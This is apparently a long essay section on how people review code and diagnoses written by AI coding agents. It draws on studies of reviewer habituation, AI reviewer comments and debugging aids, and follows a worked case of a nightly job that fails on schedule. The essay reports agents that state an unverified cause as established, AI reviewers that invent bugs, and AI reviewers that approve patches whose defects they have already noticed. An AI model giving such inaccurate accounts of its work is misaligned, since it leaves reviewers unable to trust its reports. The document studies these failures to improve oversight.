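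Reviewers may also become less demanding with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. From the first half of their reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

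Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the same reviewers who became more willing to approve also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since it gives reviewers more to approve and less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time, which is hard because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

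Agarwal and colleagues compare this result with their finding that fewer agent-written requests were being merged without any human review. Both trends could be real, because one concerns whether anybody reviews a change and the other concerns how much reviewers object to. But a recorded review isn't always independent. Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who had examined the change was the developer who had started the agent.

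### Checking a description claim by claim

These results suggest a procedure for reviewers to follow when they open the description, though nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines the comparison they already make with trying a counterexample, which they tend to do only when they are suspicious.

1. **List the description's claims.** Each claim should be small enough to be true or false by itself. "Fixes the timeout caused by the new backups" contains at least three: that the backups are new, that they cause the timeout, and that the change fixes it. The reviewer should also look through the diff for changes that the description doesn't mention, since Gong and colleagues found omissions to be the second most common problem.
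2. **Trace each claim to particular lines or to a test run.** A claim about what the code does can often be traced to lines. A claim about what happens when it runs needs a run, and a claim about a cause needs a run in which the supposed cause is absent.
3. **Construct one input meant to break the change.** The reviewer does this even if everything so far looks right.
4. **Mark what remains unverified.** The reviewer then decides whether approval depends on it.

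For the London job, the list might look like this:

| Claim | What would verify it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The job now retries for up to an hour | The lines containing the loop and its time limit | Verified by reading |
| The backups are new and load the database heavily | The backup schedule and the database's load records | Verified from records |
| With retries, the job finishes by morning | A trial run overnight | Verified by a run |
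| The backups make the job time out | A run on a night without backups | Not verified |

The first three claims hold, but together they provide little support for the fourth. A reviewer who counts verified claims will feel that the description is mostly confirmed, much as a reader of an under-specified comment does. It is safer to ask which claims the decision depends on. Approving the retries as a stopgap depends on the first and third, while closing the ticket as solved depends on the fourth.

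The third step takes the most thought. One way to find an input is to take each claim in the documentation and look for a case where code that violated it would behave differently. To test the claim that `common` returns unique values, the reviewer could pass a list with a repeated value, first as one argument and then as the other. The reviewing agent in the cattrs case did something similar by choosing 999, a value that was very unlikely to appear by accident. For the retry loop, the reviewer could stop the job after it has written half of the report and check whether the next attempt writes that half again.

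The reviewer should work out the correct output from the ticket or the documentation before running anything. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason why whatever comes out makes sense. For example, someone who sees the `common` assertion fail without having worked out that `[1]` is correct might blame the function.

The agent's tests need checking too. If the change fixes a bug, its new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the bug is gone. The reviewer can also break the new code deliberately, for instance by making `common` return an empty list, and see whether any test fails. Neither check can reveal that the agent misunderstood a requirement from the start, so at least one input and its expected result should come from a person or from a ticket written before the agent began.

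A reviewer won't have time to trace every claim about a large change. They can start with the claims that would do the most harm if false and mark the rest as unverified. If another AI system has commented on the change, the reviewer can treat the claims in its comments the same way.

An unverified claim doesn't always have to block the change. Nearly 44% of Rahman's respondents would typically block an AI-written change if they couldn't resolve a doubt about part of it. In the London case, blocking the change would leave the company without its morning report while somebody arranged a night without backups. The reviewer could instead merge the retries, keep the ticket open, and change the description from "fixes timeouts caused by the new backups" to "retries for up to an hour; cause of the timeouts not established". Whoever looks into the next failure will then know that the cause hasn't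 been found.

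## Using an AI reviewer's comments

An agent's description, comments and tests all support its own change. Many teams also have a second AI system look for faults in the change and post comments, and a person decides how to respond. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79% of those who used AI for review did so to understand a change. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention.

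A false comment can make the reviewer look for a fault that doesn't exist. True comments can mislead too, if the reviewer assumes the AI has checked everything it didn't comment on.

### How comments change a reviewer's search

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had seeded the programs with 48 errors, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of every seeded error in the program. The researchers had written this list and had GPT-4 reword it to look machine-made. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given, and add their own.

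| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete, correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept, average | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded errors found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

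Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. (The totals in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's own percentage.) They reported more issues with GPT-4's review than without it, but found no more of the seeded errors. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of those errors on average, so the developers added few themselves. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the seeded errors 2.2 out of 3 and that of GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. One seeded error that GPT-4 missed made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

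With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment was too small to establish that GPT-4 made no difference to finding serious errors. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a seeded error.

A single review covered about as many lines in each condition, but developers who worked alone looked at more varied parts of the code, while those with an AI review mostly looked where it pointed. A team that assigns two people to a change therefore loses some of the benefit of the second reviewer if both start from the same AI comments.

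Some of these results should change with better models, because the third condition shows that people keep the serious errors when the comments include them. GPT-4 missed more than half of the seeded errors, but current models find far more. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

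The search narrows because of how people direct their attention, and a better model may make this worse, because looking only where the comments point becomes more reasonable as the comments improve. The extra time also has a human cause. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code, so even the perfect list saved no time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. People who came to trust the comments might stop checking and finish sooner, but then they would also accept the false ones.

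The 89% may be specific to the experiment, where nobody had to change any code after keeping a comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers in real projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 60–70% of language models' comments stayed unresolved. Low adoption doesn't prove that the comments were false, because a developer can agree with a comment and still think it isn't worth the work.

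### Does it help if the AI explains itself?

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied how much an AI reviewer explained in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. Thirty-four people, about half of them developers, each judged nine changes to a public Python project, and GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. They saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with review comments added, and three with both comments and explanations attached to highlighted lines of code added.

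| | Recommendation alone | With comments | With comments and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |

Gao and colleagues' experiment does not establish that a few reasons make people compliant and more reasons make them critical. The researchers suggest something like this, partly because every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning did so after seeing the full explanations. But the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so the researchers could not compare how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. By the experiment's standard, every disagreement was a mistake, including that of a participant who overruled the AI because its argument seemed to contradict its verdict.

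The drop from 89.2% to 77.5% also isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063), and a programming error makes the result even less reliable. The study's software was meant to assign sets of changes to the three levels of explanation at random, which it did by sorting them with a function that gave random answers. Sorting routines are designed for consistent answers, and random ones make some orders more likely than others. In a simple insertion sort of three items, for example, the last item stays last half the time instead of a third of the time.

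Some changes therefore appeared too often with one level of explanation. If easy-to-judge changes appeared more often with comments alone, that could explain part of the peak in agreement. Gao and colleagues found the error themselves and say they can't rule this out. The error's effect is limited because everyone still saw one easy, one medium and one hard change at each level.

### Catching more bugs or inventing fewer

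Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real bugs it catches. An AI reviewer that posts every suspected bug usually has higher recall and lower precision than one that posts only high-confidence comments.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, measured this trade-off at OpenAI. They trained a model called CriticGPT mostly on code in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs. It caught more of these bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example of the same kind of code. But it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. When the researchers adjusted the system to prefer longer critiques, it found more real problems but also invented more.

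Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, which fits Tufano's finding that people identified few serious errors beyond those on GPT-4's list. In both experiments, people who started from the AI's comments filtered them more than they searched for other problems.

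By the end of 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every pull request of its own. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they gave up some recall for precision, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost:

chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

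Rearranged, a comment is worth posting when the chance that it is right exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment about a bug that would waste 10 hours later is worth posting if it has about a 5% chance of being right. A comment about a confusing name that would waste 15 minutes of someone's time needs about an 86% chance. One precision target for all comments would therefore suppress useful warnings about serious bugs or let through too many complaints about names.

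The formula applies only when someone checks the comment. A reviewer who passes it on unchecked saves the 10 minutes, but if the comment is false, the author may change correct code, which can waste much more than 20 minutes.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Letting a model read the whole repository and run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, so a team can sometimes improve precision and recall together. But a system tuned for precision still leaves some suspected problems unreported. The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud agent wrote on its own. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

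### Can another AI filter out the false comments?

*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models with access to the repository to decide whether review comments on Python projects were technically correct. Claude Opus 5 accepted 98.7% of the valid comments and 88.5% of the invalid ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that a comment is right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). The best general model caught only 20.8% of the invalid comments, and a model the researchers trained for the task caught 37.7%.

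These figures may not apply to bugs that an AI reviewer invents. All the comments originally came from people, and only 65 of the 435 invalid ones in the benchmark were real mistakes. The researchers created the other 370 by altering valid comments: they reversed a statement, changed a name in the code or moved the comment to the wrong place. One alteration turned "These imports are not used" into "These imports are used". A model can easily infer the intended meaning despite an error like that, although the scoring gave credit to models that pointed out the error and corrected it.

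### Approvals that describe the defect

Some AI reviewers also give a verdict on the whole change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the repository and run code. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

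| Wrong patches approved | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models approved wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the feedback identified the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it identified part of the defect. A person who read only the verdict would have missed a correct warning in more than a third of these approvals. Feedback under an approval is therefore worth reading as carefully as feedback under a rejection.

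Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The report clearly requires it for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort approved one of those. A language model judged what each report required after the reviews were finished, so the counts are rough. But they suggest that the AI reviewers often found a defect and then decided, perhaps correctly, that it was outside the task. Someone who knows the project can make that decision better.

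The study also suggests that invented bugs are less common now than with CriticGPT, at least for models that can run code. The Claude models rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of those cases, they had found a real defect that is also in the project's official fix. Only one of the 27 rejections was for a defect that did not occur. Language models classified these cases too.

### When to read the comments

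Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading an AI review. Their experiment didn't test that order, but the recommendation fits the earlier evidence on automation bias. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a summary that developers saw before reviewing with an assistant that responded only to their questions. Developers using the assistant kept their usual routine and examined all the code without relying on the AI's first hints.

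The order of review also affects how many bugs a team can expect people and AI to catch together. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. People had caught half of those bugs before the change was merged, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half (50% + 32.1%). That total depends on people still finding everything they had found before. If they read the AI's comments first and search less widely, it will be lower.

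A team can also let the author deal with the AI's comments before any human reviewer opens the change, as many OpenAI engineers do. The reviewer then sees better code, without AI comments to influence the review. But the author may dismiss a correct comment, so the reviewer should look through the dismissed ones after a first pass.

In an emergency, or when the reviewer knows too little about the code, the AI's comments may have to replace the reviewer's own search for problems. The team should record that this happened.

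### What proof to ask for

A comment that reports a bug should include an input or a failing test, the actual result, the expected result, and the source of that expectation. Suppose an AI reviewer comments on the London job that the new loop will retry forever if the database stays down. The human reviewer can check this in a few minutes by shortening the time limit in a test copy and disconnecting the database. If the loop stops at the limit, the reported bug doesn't exist.

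Proof also changes which comments are worth posting. If a failing test cuts the time for checking from 10 minutes to 2, the comment about the confusing name needs a 63% chance of being right instead of 86%. (A name can't fail a test, of course, but the same saving applies to any small bug that can.)

A demonstration shows what the code does, but not that the behaviour is wrong. In Shen's study, 216 of the 232 rejections included an input with its output, or a command the model had run with its result. Only 16 did not, so at least 11 of the 27 rejections of correct patches included such a demonstration. As with the agent's own tests, the expected result has to come from the ticket, the documentation or a person.

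Some good comments can't be backed by a test, such as a warning that two modules now depend on each other in a way that will make later changes difficult. A team that discards every comment without a test will lose these. Instead of a test, the team can ask the reviewer for a specific consequence, such as the next change that would become harder.

### Searching where the AI posted nothing

An AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a change is right. Shen and colleagues estimate that if 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, 90.9% of those that Opus approves at medium effort will be correct, so about one approved patch in eleven would still be wrong.

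When an AI reviewer comments on a file, the rest of the file may still contain bugs. In Yang's benchmark, AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in 56.2%. So in almost a quarter of runs, the AI reviewer commented on the right file but missed the known bug.

Yang and colleagues also measured which bugs AI reviewers tend to miss. An odds ratio below 1 means that an AI reviewer is less likely to catch the bug:

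| Feature | Odds ratio | Where a person can look |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change | 0.59 per standard deviation of size | Files without AI comments, before the others |
| Bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.52 | Other behaviour that the fix might have broken |
| Bug not visible in the diff | 0.38 | Callers, settings, schedules and programs that share the data |
| Usability problem, compared with a functional one | 0.45 | The feature in use |

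Research on human reviewers gives some support for starting with the files the AI did not comment on. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants, in which people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

The author's account of a change can mislead AI reviewers as well as people. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model that Yang and colleagues examined approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. AI reviewers in the benchmark spent only about 8% of their steps running code. A team can give the AI reviewer the ticket and the diff without the agent's description, and ask it to run the code. The team can also check what the reviewer ran. If it ran nothing, a lack of comments about the change's behavior is only weak evidence that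 the change works.

A lack of comments from an AI reviewer is least reassuring when correctness depends on facts outside the code. Many projects now contain prose instruction files that tell coding agents how to work there. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files. Three AI reviewers, each with access to the full repository, found between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns. They mostly missed factual errors, outdated rules and unnecessary rules. For example, one file told agents to build the project with a version of the Go language that did not exist at the time.

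The London change has two of the features in the table. It is a bug fix, and the real fault is not in the diff. An AI reviewer might suggest a longer pause between retries and a clearer log message, and both could be good ideas. The human reviewer could adopt them, resolve every comment and still not know why the job began to fail on 30 March.

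## Finding the cause of a fault

To find out why the London job began to fail, somebody has to think of a possible cause, or hypothesis, and then check it. An agent's diagnosis provides a hypothesis, which may or may not be right.

Many accounts describe debugging as a loop in which developers form, test and revise hypotheses until they find the fault. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) cites earlier research in which experts often began without a hypothesis. They built up an understanding of what the program should do and noticed where its behaviour differed. This is another reason for reviewers to look at the code before they read the agent's diagnosis.

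### Offering programmers possible causes

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) tested how much a suggested cause helps. They recruited 20 people from a graduate course in software engineering, many of whom also worked as developers, and gave each three small web programs to debug. The faults came from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Participants wrote down their hypotheses after using the program, after reading its code and documentation, and while editing and running it.

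Most of the hypotheses they formed without help were wrong. The number correct was 3 of 27 in the first stage, 9 of 35 by the second, and 15 of 38 (39%) by the end. They also had a median of two hypotheses per fault, so someone who had ruled out one wrong cause often had only one other idea.

Participants who had a correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the fault. This may be partly because better programmers are better at both finding causes and fixing them, although the analysis adjusted for experience and technical knowledge. But in 6 of the 20 failed sessions, the participant had a correct hypothesis by the second stage. One of them had worked out that the program treated a list of page elements as a single element, but then changed an unrelated part of the code.

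Each participant debugged one program without an aid, one with two suggested fault locations and one with two suggested causes. In each pair, the wrong suggestion came before the right one. The suggested causes came with steps for testing them. For the program with the list of elements, the first suggestion was that the code set the wrong style property, and the second was that it mishandled the list.

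| Aid | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two fault locations | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Two possible causes | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Alaboudi and LaToza report that the possible causes made people six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The success rate rose from 55% to 80%, a factor of about 1.45. The odds of success rose from 1.2 (11 successes to 9 failures) to 4 (16 to 4), a factor of 3.3, and adjusting for the task and the participants' backgrounds raised that factor to 6.24. With 20 sessions per condition, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

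Showing participants the fault locations had no detectable benefit. By the second stage, 45% of participants had a correct hypothesis whether or not they had seen the locations. One participant said that the aid narrowed the search to a few lines but gave no idea how to fix them.

The two suggestions in this experiment always included a correct cause, so anyone who tested both would find it. The result supports giving people a list of causes with a test for each, but it has little bearing on the London pull request, which offers a single wrong cause and no test. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the causes from the benefit of the testing steps.

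In an episode from the same paper, a developer who was broadcasting his work online couldn't compile a face-detection program. He first blamed a print statement, then spent about 20 minutes trying causes from Stack Overflow that had been correct for somebody else's program but not for his. Two viewers suggested that he had linked a library incorrectly. He searched for how to link it and fixed the fault.

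### Pointing to a line of code

Tools that point to suspicious lines of code are much older than language models. Tarantula, for example, compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones, and ranks each line by how suspicious it looks. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested this ranking with graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. In the main experiment, 24 students had half an hour each to fix two faults, one in the game Tetris and one in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text. Each student had the ranking for only one of the two tasks.

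On average, the ranking made no significant difference to either task. The ten students who completed both tasks finished Tetris, the easier one, faster with the ranking (8:51 minutes) than without it (14:28). Parnin and Orso had expected more benefit on the harder task, but found none.

The faulty line's position in the list seemed to matter little. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault from 7th to 35th place for half of them and the NanoXML fault from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, though a study this small could easily miss one. Students jumped around the list instead of reading it in order, and many said they sometimes scanned it for a line that would confirm what they already suspected. In a list of dozens of lines, someone with a wrong idea has a good chance of finding a line that seems to support it.

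Students who saw the faulty line rarely recognised it as the fault. Ten in the main experiment clicked on it, and nine of them went on using the tool for another ten minutes on average.

Showing programmers where a fault is may still help them repair the fault itself rather than its symptom. In the Tetris task, a square block rose when the player rotated it because the program stored an invalid number of orientations for squares. Several students without the ranking left that number alone and changed the rotation code so that the block stopped rising. Nobody who used the ranking did this. The London retry loop is the same sort of fix, since it stops the failure without correcting the fault.

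An experiment by Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, happens to include a case where the location is wrong. They gave each of 103 programmers one of four short Python programs to fix, along with either Python's standard error message or a version rewritten by a small language model. Participants rated the rewritten messages, especially those in the shorter style, more favourably on several measures. They fixed the program in 72% of cases with a rewritten message and 60% with the standard one, a difference too small to be reliable.

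For one of the four programs, the standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten messages gave the right line and the cause.

| Program | Fixed with standard message | Fixed with rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard message points to the wrong line | 3 of 9 (33%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| The other three | 18 of 26 (69%) | 38 of 51 (75%) |

One would expect this pattern if a wrong location sends people to the wrong place. But the gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, and Moraru and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. The rewritten messages also explained the error in plainer words, so the location wasn't the only difference.

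### Following a wrong lead

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) recorded what people do with wrong suggestions from an AI model. Twenty-five volunteers had two hours to fix nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers can state formally what each routine must do. A program prover checked mathematically whether each fix met that specification. Ten volunteers could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 worked without AI.

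Overall, the volunteers without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong fixes. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. Novice programmers, however, did better with AI.

In the recordings, Huang and colleagues saw what they call hallucination loops, in which the model guessed wrong about the fault, the volunteer tried the model's fix, and the prover rejected it. The volunteer then tried to repair the fix, often without understanding why it had failed. Some volunteers submitted one small variation after another.

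A reliable check had shown these volunteers that the fix was wrong, but they kept working from the diagnosis behind it. This is an easy mistake to make, because a fix can fail over its details even when the diagnosis is right. If the London job had kept failing after an hour of retries, the team could have gone on blaming the backups and extended the retries to two hours.

Volunteers could also mislead the model. Some told it that the formal specification was at fault, which steered it away from the real problem.

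The groups were too small for statistical tests, and all four volunteers who did not turn up were in the AI group. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer wrong guesses about programs this small.

Current agents still make many mistakes when they look for the cause of a fault in a large system. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents reports of 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which run across many machines, and asked which blocks of code had caused each failure. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of the blocks that human annotators had identified as the cause, but more than half of the blocks it named were not ones the annotators had identified.

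The wording of the bug report made a large difference. When the report had no usable stack trace (a list of the calls in progress when a program crashed), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks if the report named a faulty method, and 65.6% if the report mentioned none of the faulty code. A ticket that mentions only that a nightly job timed out is an example of the second case.

One of the bugs was in ZooKeeper, software that helps servers coordinate. The bug report focused on the quorum, the group of servers that must agree before a change takes effect. Agents often searched only the folder of quorum code and gave a coherent diagnosis, but the fault was in a file outside that folder.

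Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. In 98 of the 124 runs they could trace, the final diagnosis included one of the first two source files the agent had opened. The agent may simply have started in the right place in many of these runs, since 71 of them succeeded. But the other 27 account for more than half of the 44 unsuccessful runs. Most of the traced runs used older models, so current ones may be better at revising an early diagnosis.

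A reviewer can't tell from a confident description whether the agent compared several causes or kept the first one that seemed to fit. A second run that reaches the same diagnosis adds only modest support for it if both runs started from the same misleading ticket.

Two studies compared a poor diagnosis with no diagnosis, but AI models, not people, made the repairs. In a six-bug pilot by Jiang and colleagues, a repair agent edited the faulty code in 50% of attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 11% when it had none, and 0% when it had a poor one. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports a study of 12 bugs in which explanations with low quality scores sometimes led to fewer successful repairs than no explanation.

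A low score in that study doesn't always mean the explanation was false, because the score also covered readability and brevity. An explanation could earn the point for being grounded in the code just by mentioning two lines or function names. The agent's account of the London backups could pass that test easily.

None of these experiments compared programmers who were given a single false cause with programmers who were given nothing, so the evidence that a false cause misdirects people's search is indirect. The hallucination loops and the misleading error message both suggest that it does, but they can't show how often this happens or how much time people lose.

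### Faults in trained models

When the faulty system is a trained model, its code may be fine, and the fault may be a pattern it learned from bad data. People who debug models often use attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input mattered to the output.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners use two popular tools of this kind on a model that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The model therefore learned to associate age 38 with a high income, and a chart of its behaviour had a spike at that age.

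Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One participant accepted it with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart accurately showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently, but the participant took this as a fact about people's incomes and so missed the fault in the data.

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category.

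Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with labels scrambled so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. The scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their ratings of whether it was ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it towards the "ready" end of the scale. One person who saw scrambled charts wrote a rationale for the supposedly important inputs.

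The unchanged ratings are less alarming given that both groups rated the same model, which was right about 90% of the time on test data. Someone who cared mainly about accuracy had no reason to rate it lower. The survey does show that people can come up with a sensible explanation for a chart with the wrong labels.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied attributions for images, shown as heat maps like those in Kayser's X-ray study. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for identifying animals. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and heat maps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

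| Model | Median rating, by heat-map method |
|---|---|
| No known fault | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relied on the background of the picture | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model that had lost some of its training and one that had to judge unfamiliar breeds. When the model relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they were still unsure whether to reject the model, and some recommended it.

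Separate tests by Adebayo and colleagues help to explain these results. In one, the heat maps highlighted the background when a model relied on it, so the information was there for people to use. In another, the heat maps for a training picture looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong, so even a careful person could not use them to find a wrong label.

People who can't identify the breeds themselves couldn't judge the model by whether its predictions were right. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether such people would use the heat maps more. A heat map helps only when the misleading cue is in a specific part of the picture. If a model relied on overall brightness, there would be no particular spot for the map to highlight.

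The surest evidence that the model relied on the background came from changing the input. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. They then showed it sky and bamboo with no animals, and it still sorted the pictures into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. A model that had learned to recognise animals could not have done that. Someone debugging a program can likewise look for a case where two possible causes would lead to different results.

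### Settling the London case

A reviewer needs more than one possible cause to compare. A useful way to find others is to list everything that changed shortly before the first failure. For the London job, that list would include the backups and might include the clocks. Checking only recent code changes would miss both.

The next step is to write down what each cause predicts:

| Observation | If the backups overload the database | If the closing record isn't there yet |
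|---|---|---|
| Message in the log | Database timeout | Database timeout |
| Retrying for an hour | Works once the load eases | Works once the record exists, at 01:00 |
| Closing record at 00:30 | Present | Missing |
| One attempt at 00:30, backups off | Succeeds | Fails |
| One attempt at 01:15, backups running | Times out | Succeeds |

The original reviewer had only the first two rows, which are the same for both causes. The job writes the same log message whether the database is overloaded or the job has waited too long for a record, but the message looks like evidence for an overloaded database because it contains the word "database". The last three rows can distinguish the causes.

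Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviewer thinks the backups are 80% likely to be the cause and the missing record 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Retrying for an hour might work on 90% of nights if the backups are the cause, and will work practically every night if the record is missing. A successful retry therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9, to 3.6 to 1. The reviewer should now be about 78% sure that the backups are the cause, slightly less than before, even though the fix worked.

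Suppose the job makes one attempt at 00:30 with the backups off, and it fails. If the backups were the cause, the job might still fail 5% of the time for some unrelated reason. If the record is missing, it will fail about 98% of the time. The odds that the backups are the cause therefore fall from 3.6 to 3.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. This one failed run is much stronger evidence than the successful retry.

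The team has to set up this run carefully, because small changes make it useless:

- **The retries must be off**, or the team must look only at the first attempt. Otherwise the job will succeed soon after 01:00, and the team will conclude that switching off the backups cured it.
- **The job must still start at 00:30.** Moving it to 02:00 to avoid the backups would also make it succeed, but only because the record would be there by then.
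- **Nothing else should change that night**, or a success will have two possible explanations.

The company can delay the backups until 02:00 for one night, so that none are running on the database at 00:30 and none are skipped.

A reviewer who has thought of the missing record can do an easier check by looking for it in the database at 00:30. If it isn't there but appears at 01:00, its absence very likely caused the fault. The team can then run the job at 01:15 with the backups on. If the job succeeds, heavy load alone isn't stopping it.

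A reviewer who has never thought of the clocks can't choose that check. The run without backups is still worth doing, because it needs no rival hypothesis. If the run fails, the reviewer knows that the backups aren't the whole explanation, but not what else is involved.

The next clue can come from the retry log, which will show a series of failures followed by a success if the job tries every five minutes. Backups are likely to take different amounts of time on different nights, whereas the closing record appears at 01:00 every night. A success at about 01:00 on one night could still mean that the backups finished then. After a week of successes just after 01:00, the reviewer can check which programs are scheduled for that time and find the one that writes the closing record at midnight UTC. The successful retries didn't prove the diagnosis, but their timing could have helped to correct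 it.

### From the cause to the person responsible

None of the debugging studies above asked participants whom they blamed for a fault, so they provide little evidence about whether an explanation shifts blame between an AI system, its user and its developer. The closest evidence is how Kaur's participants reacted when a chart puzzled them. Some assumed that the tool's makers had a reason for what it showed, because the tool was public and popular. Two others decided that the tool was failing to explain anything and used it less. With 11 people and no comparison group, this suggests only that reactions vary.

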